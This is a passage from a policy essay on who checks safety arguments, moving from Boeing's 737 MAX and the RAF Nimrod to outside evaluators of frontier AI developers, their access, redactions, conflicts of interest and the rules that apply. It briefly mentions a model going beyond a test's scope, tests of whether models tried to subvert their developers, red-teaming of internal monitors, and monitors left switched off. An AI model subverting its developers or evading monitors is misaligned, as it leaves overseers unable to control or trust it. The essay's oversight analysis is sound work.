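In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA had the authority to refuse, but it agreed. The officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

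Some of the FAA's own specialists knew enough to object, but managers overruled them and sided with Boeing about a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team commissioned by the FAA, also concluded that the FAA had delegated extensively, that its Boeing office might have too few engineers, and that Boeing's procedures hindered free communication with the agency. The committee staff investigated delegation only at Boeing, so their findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

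More independence alone would not have been enough. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If they were right, an impartial checker who only compared the aircraft with the rules would have approved it too.

### What changed after the crashes

In March 2019 the FAA opened an office to oversee delegation, but Congress had ordered it in a law passed before the first crash. The international team recommended that the FAA be more directly involved in safety-critical work and make sure representatives could speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. Good Morning America reported that a Senate committee was considering a bill to strengthen oversight when the House report came out in September 2020.

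That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and requires the FAA to approve new representatives. It also prohibits manufacturers from interfering with the representatives' work.

The law improves the FAA's access to information and gives representatives some protection, but the representatives still work for the manufacturer. One who reports a serious flaw may delay an aircraft that colleagues' jobs depend on. Disclosure helps only if someone at the FAA has the time and knowledge to understand the documents.

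### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, already had a safety case. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems charged several hundred thousand pounds for the work, which took four years and ended in 2005.

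BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the official review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. For many of these, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work. The fatal hazard was one of those it had not dealt with properly. Fuel could leak onto a very hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach in flight. That compartment had no automatic fire suppression, and the safety case did not address its absence.

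At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained, as Parallel Project Training also reports. Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

QinetiQ, a formally independent adviser with technical expertise, was supposed to protect the ministry from accepting bad work. BAE Systems misled QinetiQ's representatives, but the review still held QinetiQ partly responsible because it had supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports, even though it had access to the evidence.

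The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew how people actually flew and maintained the aircraft. None of them helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed, so the people deciding whether the aircraft was safe could not use the crews' knowledge.

Reorganisation and savings targets also played a part. A chapter of the review, republished as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, explains that the ministry was concentrating on them while an ageing fleet needed more care. A checker whose employer wants a project finished cheaply is under pressure even if nobody asks for a particular answer.

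### Haddon-Cave on paper exercises

The 2009 review found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced long, obscure documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and usually reached the conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors tended to examine the process rather than the substance. They could confirm that a hazard log existed and was correctly formatted and signed without asking why so many of its entries were still open.

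Witnesses had already made similar criticisms at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Others said that safety cases written by outside consultants didn't work, and that employees had contributed more than their managers expected.

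Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The regulator or the armed services would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also defined the case more modestly than Defence Standard 00-56 did, as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" rather than a "compelling, comprehensive and valid" case that a system was safe.

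People who write the case in-house have more relevant knowledge and are more likely to use the case. They are still not independent, because a squadron that needs its aircraft has its own reasons to accept them. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each case, which could have left the regulator checking its own work.

The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave noted in a 2009 statement. Slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014) list the four that the government rejected. These include the name "risk cases", a professional body for safety experts, and a proposal that the new regulator take over the release to service, the formal clearance for a type of aircraft to fly.

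### Duty holders, assessors and the Military Aviation Authority

British military aviation now distinguishes more clearly between owning a risk and checking it. A duty holder is a named officer who is personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command. Duty holders sit at three levels, from local commanders up to the head of the service. A duty holder who can't make the risk tolerable has to refer it upwards or stop the flying.

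Under *MASSC*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on aircraft safety cases, operators have to find and control the risks of their own flying, because they know the aircraft. The people who buy the equipment have their own responsibilities. Named staff at the ministry's procurement organisation receive theirs in a formal letter, which may authorise them to give the organisation's final signature on key documents (DE&S, 2025).

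An independent safety auditor or assessor advises the people who sign. Organisations use the two titles loosely, but an audit generally checks whether a project followed its safety plan, while an assessment judges whether the evidence shows that the system is safe. A project like the Nimrod's could therefore fail an assessment even if it passed an audit.

Assessors normally give an opinion and leave the decision to the officer who will operate the aircraft. This keeps responsibility with the officer, but it also lets the officer reject the assessor's advice. An evaluator should therefore ask for the assessor's report as well as the decision, and for a written explanation wherever the two differ.

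The Military Aviation Authority regulates military airworthiness. It started work on 1 April 2010, according to DefenceTalk's *New Military Aviation Authority Begins Work* (2010), and took over from several organisations that had each regulated part of the field. In 2014 it had 250 staff, 60% of them military, and its head was accountable to the defence secretary. It has been part of the Defence Safety Authority since 2015.

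This arrangement makes the regulator independent of individual projects and squadrons, but not of the ministry. Military staff may also return to a service they have been regulating. One safeguard is to have outsiders check the regulator, as Haddon-Cave recommended. An external panel audited it in 2012, and again in 2014 to see how it had responded to the first audit, according to the panel's *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014* (2015).

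### Who accepts risk in the American military

Under the US Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the officials who buy a system accept its risks, and the most senior official accepts the most serious ones.

| Risk rating | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's senior acquisition executive, or the department's | Yes |
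| Serious | An official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The manager of the programme | No |

Someone with the right rank has to accept each risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For example, if the developers of the army's uncrewed truck left out required safety work and recorded a high risk, the acquisition executive would have to accept it, rather than the programme's manager. The representative of the soldiers who will use the truck would have to agree first.

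The hazard rating is the weak point because managers have a reason to rate hazards too low. A manager who rates a hazard "medium" can make the decision alone, but a "serious" rating requires two other people to agree and may delay the work by months. Someone outside the programme should therefore check the ratings just below each boundary.

The department also requires independent technical reviews. The acquisition executive approves the reviewers, to keep them free of influence from the programme's managers, and receives their findings directly. The manager must then correct the problems to the executive's satisfaction. Independent reviewers therefore report to someone who can withhold approval, which did not happen in practice with QinetiQ on the Nimrod. Smaller programmes may choose reviewers from within their own organisation, which makes independence harder to achieve.

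According to slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration of the system and a given operating environment. If accidents or users' reports later show that a risk is higher than expected, someone has to accept the revised risk, according to the text of the military safety standard in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. Retraining the truck's neural network should probably count as a new configuration, in which case someone would have to decide again whether to accept the risk after every retraining.

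The British duty holder commands the people who fly the aircraft, and the American official is responsible for buying the system. The commander sees more of the danger but may need the aircraft for tomorrow's mission, while the procurement official is further from the mission but has a budget and a schedule to protect. Both need an outside assessor, who is more independent than either of them.

### What assessors have to know

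Safety assessors, unlike pilots, generally have no licence. In Britain, the government rejected a professional body, which left much of the standard-setting to voluntary groups. A working group at the Institution of Engineering and Technology publishes a code of practice and a competency framework for independent safety assessors. It also aims to define minimum standards and identify suitable training. A customer can ask a candidate to meet the framework, but that is weaker than a legal requirement.

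*Sufficient Assurance?* (Spriggs, 2020), a presentation to the group, advises assessors to reject a document that does not state clear claims and support them with evidence, and to ask its author for a tutorial if they can't read the notation. It adds that a gap in the evidence may be more worrying than a result that contradicts the argument, because a bad result usually refutes only one sub-claim, while a gap may mean that the argument needs a major change.

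Spriggs also advises reviewers to look at the argument while the authors are still developing it, when there is time to ask for missing evidence. But by the end, the reviewers may be defending an argument they helped to design. A project can reduce this problem by having a second assessor read the finished case.

Assessing machine learning requires further skills. The truck's assessor has to judge the training data and decide which test results still apply after retraining. Someone could have assessed braking systems for 20 years without learning either skill. The working group's December 2020 list of guidance included nothing specifically on machine learning, although the group's next webinar was about AI and functional safety.

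More recent guidance has focused on testing such systems. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 American guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems during development. Such a guidebook can help assessors ask better questions, but it does not qualify them to judge a safety case. Neither civil aviation nor defence seems to have a generally accepted qualification for assessing machine learning yet.

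An outside check, which SORA requires for its highest level of assurance, does not solve this, because the outsider may know less about neural networks than the developer. The army could appoint a safety engineer and a machine-learning specialist to assess its truck together. Each would have to understand enough of the other's work to notice problems that span both fields, such as a detector that performs well on average but misses people lying down. Even experienced safety experts disagree about why a flaw matters, so the army should test the pair on a case with known flaws before relying on their judgement. It may also struggle to find a specialist who has never worked for the truck's developer and does not hope to work there.

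## Who checks the argument for frontier AI models

The developer of a frontier AI model usually writes the safety case or risk report, reviews it and decides what to do about it. Hardly anyone has power over such a model comparable to that of the FAA, which can keep an airliner on the ground until the evidence satisfies it, or a British duty holder, who can stop a squadron from flying. Outsiders can criticise the argument, and in 2026 some began working inside the companies, but they depend on the developer for most of what they see.

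### The present checkers

The four requirements for the refinery's checkers (independence, competence, access and authority to refuse) give roughly these results for frontier AI.

| Checker | Independence | Competence | Access | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal reviewers | Low | High | Nearly complete | Whatever their managers grant |
| METR and other non-profit evaluators | Disputed | High, but they have few staff | Deep at some companies, by agreement | None |
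| Government institutes, such as Britain's AISI | Independent of the developer | High | By agreement | None |
| Commercial auditors | Doubtful if the developer pays | Varies | Set by contract | None, unless the contract grants it |
| Academics using public documents | High | Varies | Low | None |

Internal reviewers know the models and can question whoever ran a test. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the 2025 pilot report for Anthropic, and Bowman and colleagues published that review alongside METR's. But internal reviewers, like Boeing's authorised representatives, work for the company whose product they are checking. Sharing their comments with an outside reviewer helps by showing what worried the best-informed readers. For its May 2026 review, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

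Academics have less information than the developer. Barrett and colleagues had so little contact with Google DeepMind that they had to choose their own threshold for severe harm. A developer's public report may also be more definite than the private version. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An academic with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

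A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, and it can publish unwelcome results. AISI disclosed the incident in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a test, and did so before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts. But British ministers still rely on companies to cooperate. In September 2026 the House of Commons science committee asked in a letter whether "current voluntary commitments" remained sufficient or the government was considering new legal duties (House of Commons, 2026). The same month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed the question of whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing.

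Governments can have conflicts of interest too. The science committee objected in its letter that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, intended to keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. ARIA does not review safety cases, but an institute that does would need rules against such arrangements.

Government institutes may also be less separate from the non-profits than they appear. METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties spread scarce expertise, but a second review adds little if the second reviewer learned from the first what to look for.

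Commercial firms could supply more staff. Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Anthropic's models to businesses, which gives Accenture a reason to want the models to look safe. At OpenAI, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a contractor who helps to fix a system is not well placed to judge it independently.

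### How METR's terms changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments under several different sets of terms.

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews with key staff | Parts of the report |
| Reviews of the February 2026 reports | Unredacted reports and answers to questions | Parts of the reports |
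| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | The whole review, because Anthropic had a veto |
| Assessment of AI-driven research, November 2026 | Internal data, and about 15 staff interviews | Any non-public information, but not the highest-level conclusions |
| Embedded team, announced on 15 October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information in categories defined in advance |

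The veto made the October review weaker evidence than its wording suggests. Anthropic allowed METR to publish a harsh verdict, which counts in the company's favour, but readers couldn't be sure it would have allowed a harsher one. If a company blocked the worst fifth of its reviews, the published ones would be more favourable on average than the full set, even if each one was honest.

The embedded team has stronger rights. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team consists of six METR employees, that Anthropic has given them office space and company equipment, and that Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require redactions in the agreed categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*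 (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR cannot overrule a redaction it considers unjustified, but it can warn readers about it, which is useful if people outside the company react. With no independent person to settle disputes, the company could redact a lot of safety evidence by reading "model architectures" broadly.

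Working inside a company also lets evaluators examine models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its public release. Much of the risk also depends on procedures that a tester who receives only the finished model cannot check, such as whether the monitors cover every place where the model runs.

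### What the November redactions removed

METR's assessment of AI-driven research shows that evaluators can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took about six person-months, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks.

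METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

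Readers of the assessment can see METR's conclusion and roughly what kind of evidence it had, but they must trust METR's judgement because they cannot tell how likely the same evidence would have been if the conclusion were false. That trust is harder to give when, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR (2025) viewed the redactions in the pilot more favourably, considering them justified on balance. This may be partly because the subject was different. An argument about whether a model can hide its reasoning depends mostly on the model's behaviour, which a company can describe without helping its competitors much. Evidence about the pace of the company's research is closer to a trade secret.

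The agreement for the November assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, so the assessment was not a test of the embedded team's narrower terms. Under those terms, some of the evidence might have been released, but probably not all of it, because they still allow model architecture to be redacted.

### Anthropic's reasons and Parliament's request

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

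Companies can also defend commercial secrecy on safety grounds, because if rapid progress is itself dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. But the same argument can justify hiding anything that makes a company competitive, and the company benefits from the secrecy whether or not the public does. Without seeing the evidence, a reader can't tell whether safety or commercial advantage was the deciding reason for withholding it.

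Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to ask for the unredacted assessment. In a reply on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused because the omitted information was sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

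Byrne (2026) answered the same day and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's explanation reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sound, and Anthropic had already accepted it in practice by showing the material to METR. The remaining objection is security, since each additional copy increases the chance of a leak. Attackers target even specialist evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on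 security.

Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting the committee read the document in a secure room. The committee would also need a technical adviser, because even the researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure what to conclude from the evidence. A second team of specialists with the same access as METR would probably be more useful than the committee for checking METR's judgement, though only the committee answers to voters.

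### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay is polemical, but it begins with METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

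The financial links between METR and Anthropic are more indirect. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, supported the research centre that METR grew out of. According to Gyges, METR has since received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

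METR's published work is some evidence that it doesn't only want to please Anthropic. It called Anthropic's August report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. METR employees also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with someone from Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies, according to METR's *Updates*. Yet METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating each time. Friends who work in the same field may share assumptions about which dangers are plausible, and a disclosure form would not reveal those assumptions.

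The tokens seem the easiest problem to fix, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and could probably afford to buy more of them itself. But only the company can provide access. An evaluator that loses access to a leading developer loses much of what makes its work valuable, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel even if it takes no money from the developer.

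Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company with thousands. Whether it is too small depends on the task. Six person-months is enough to examine one question in some depth, and is more than the outside team spent on Google DeepMind's whole inability case, but it is far too little to check that every safeguard is running. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, and investigators thought even that might be too few.

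The objection about power is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end its agreement with METR. Anthropic has compared the arrangement with banking, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them. Ending the agreement after a bad report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some influence, but a company facing a serious commercial threat might accept the embarrassment.

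According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 for government support of embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. If a government paid the evaluators and could require the company to keep them, that would answer much of what Gyges says about money and power, but it would not by itself let the evaluators stop a release.

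### OpenAI's narrower agreements

After Anthropic's pledge, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the evaluation organisation Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets only the access its assessment needs.

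METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It may set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
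- Models have not attempted subversion while working inside the company.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These claims are narrower than "the risk is low", and a reviewer could find evidence that clearly refutes one of them. For example, a log of a single real attempt would refute the third. Together the claims resemble parts of Anthropic's argument, but here the outsiders have agreed in advance which claims they will test.

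OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

That last right matters because a refusal is evidence. Suppose OpenAI would decline to attest to one in ten harmless statements and six in ten damaging ones. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that a statement was damaging should raise that estimate to 60% after a refusal. The restriction could still discourage the most useful conversations. Boeing's representatives knew things that never reached the FAA, and an AI company's employee may be willing to describe a problem that the company will not confirm.

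### What the rules require

Four sets of rules bear on external review, and they differ most in whether anyone outside the company may reject its case.

| Rules | External review | Who may reject the case | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | The European Commission, which can restrict or withdraw the model | A general duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk |
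| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose any they use | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties | The developer's own published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties | The developer's own published framework |
| White House accord | Outside auditors, due by 31 December 2026 | Nobody | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |

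The European code is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send the AI Office a report that justifies their decision to release a model. The code also asks them to have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or they search and can't find anyone qualified. Testing the model is a smaller job than reviewing the whole argument for releasing it.

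Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and don't need the Commission's approval before release, though the Commission can intervene later if it has serious concerns. This makes the Commission the nearest thing to a regulator that can reject a frontier safety case, but it would have to do so without an agreed limit on the probability of harm.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This definition is more precise than "severe harm", but developers still decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which can include a materially false or misleading statement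 about the risk. A company that honestly reported a high risk and released its model anyway would not face that penalty unless its own framework ruled out the release.

New York came closer to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Someone could have argued in court that a safety case failed that test. The state then rewrote the law to resemble California's and dropped the prohibition, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

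In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented their new arrangements as part of meeting that pledge. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

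The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards will cover internal controls, such as who approves a release and whether monitors are working. An auditor can confirm that a company has these controls without deciding whether its model is safe. If the companies also want auditors to judge the safety argument, they will have to put that in the contract and say what happens if an auditor rejects the argument.

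### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues described in *Frontier AI Auditing* how a more demanding system might work. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, verify a company's safety and security claims, and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

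The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is the best that existed in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, which involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risk across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company on any matter significant enough to affect the result.

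The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise describe audits of very different depth. METR's November assessment had the deep access of level 2, but it covered only one kind of risk, so applying that level to all of Anthropic's safety work would be misleading. A thorough audit might also find that a model is dangerous, so a high level would not mean that the model is safe.

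Several of the recommendations address problems that METR and its critics have described. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from the industry. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might receive a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators received the full one. Regulators who had the full report could check the redactions. Findings would lapse when their main assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major new release.

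Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation would give auditors a reason to be strict, since the company they check currently has far more influence over their future than anyone else does.

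The proposal relies largely on financial incentives to get companies to accept audits. Governments could require an audit before buying a model for defence or health care, and could require frontier developers on public contracts to carry explicit insurance against AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has good reason to read the audit report carefully. These incentives should work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes and the company responsible might no longer exist to be sued.

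Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could become auditors, so they have an interest in the market its recommendations would create. The paper also says that a listed author does not necessarily endorse all of it. Neither point makes the recommendations wrong, but before adopting them, governments should get advice from people who will not be selling audits.

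The gap between levels 2 and 4 affects every review published so far. METR can interview staff, examine data and request anything it knows exists. But an audit now feasible might not detect that a company had deleted a damaging log before the evaluators arrived, or had shown them a monitor that it normally left switched off.
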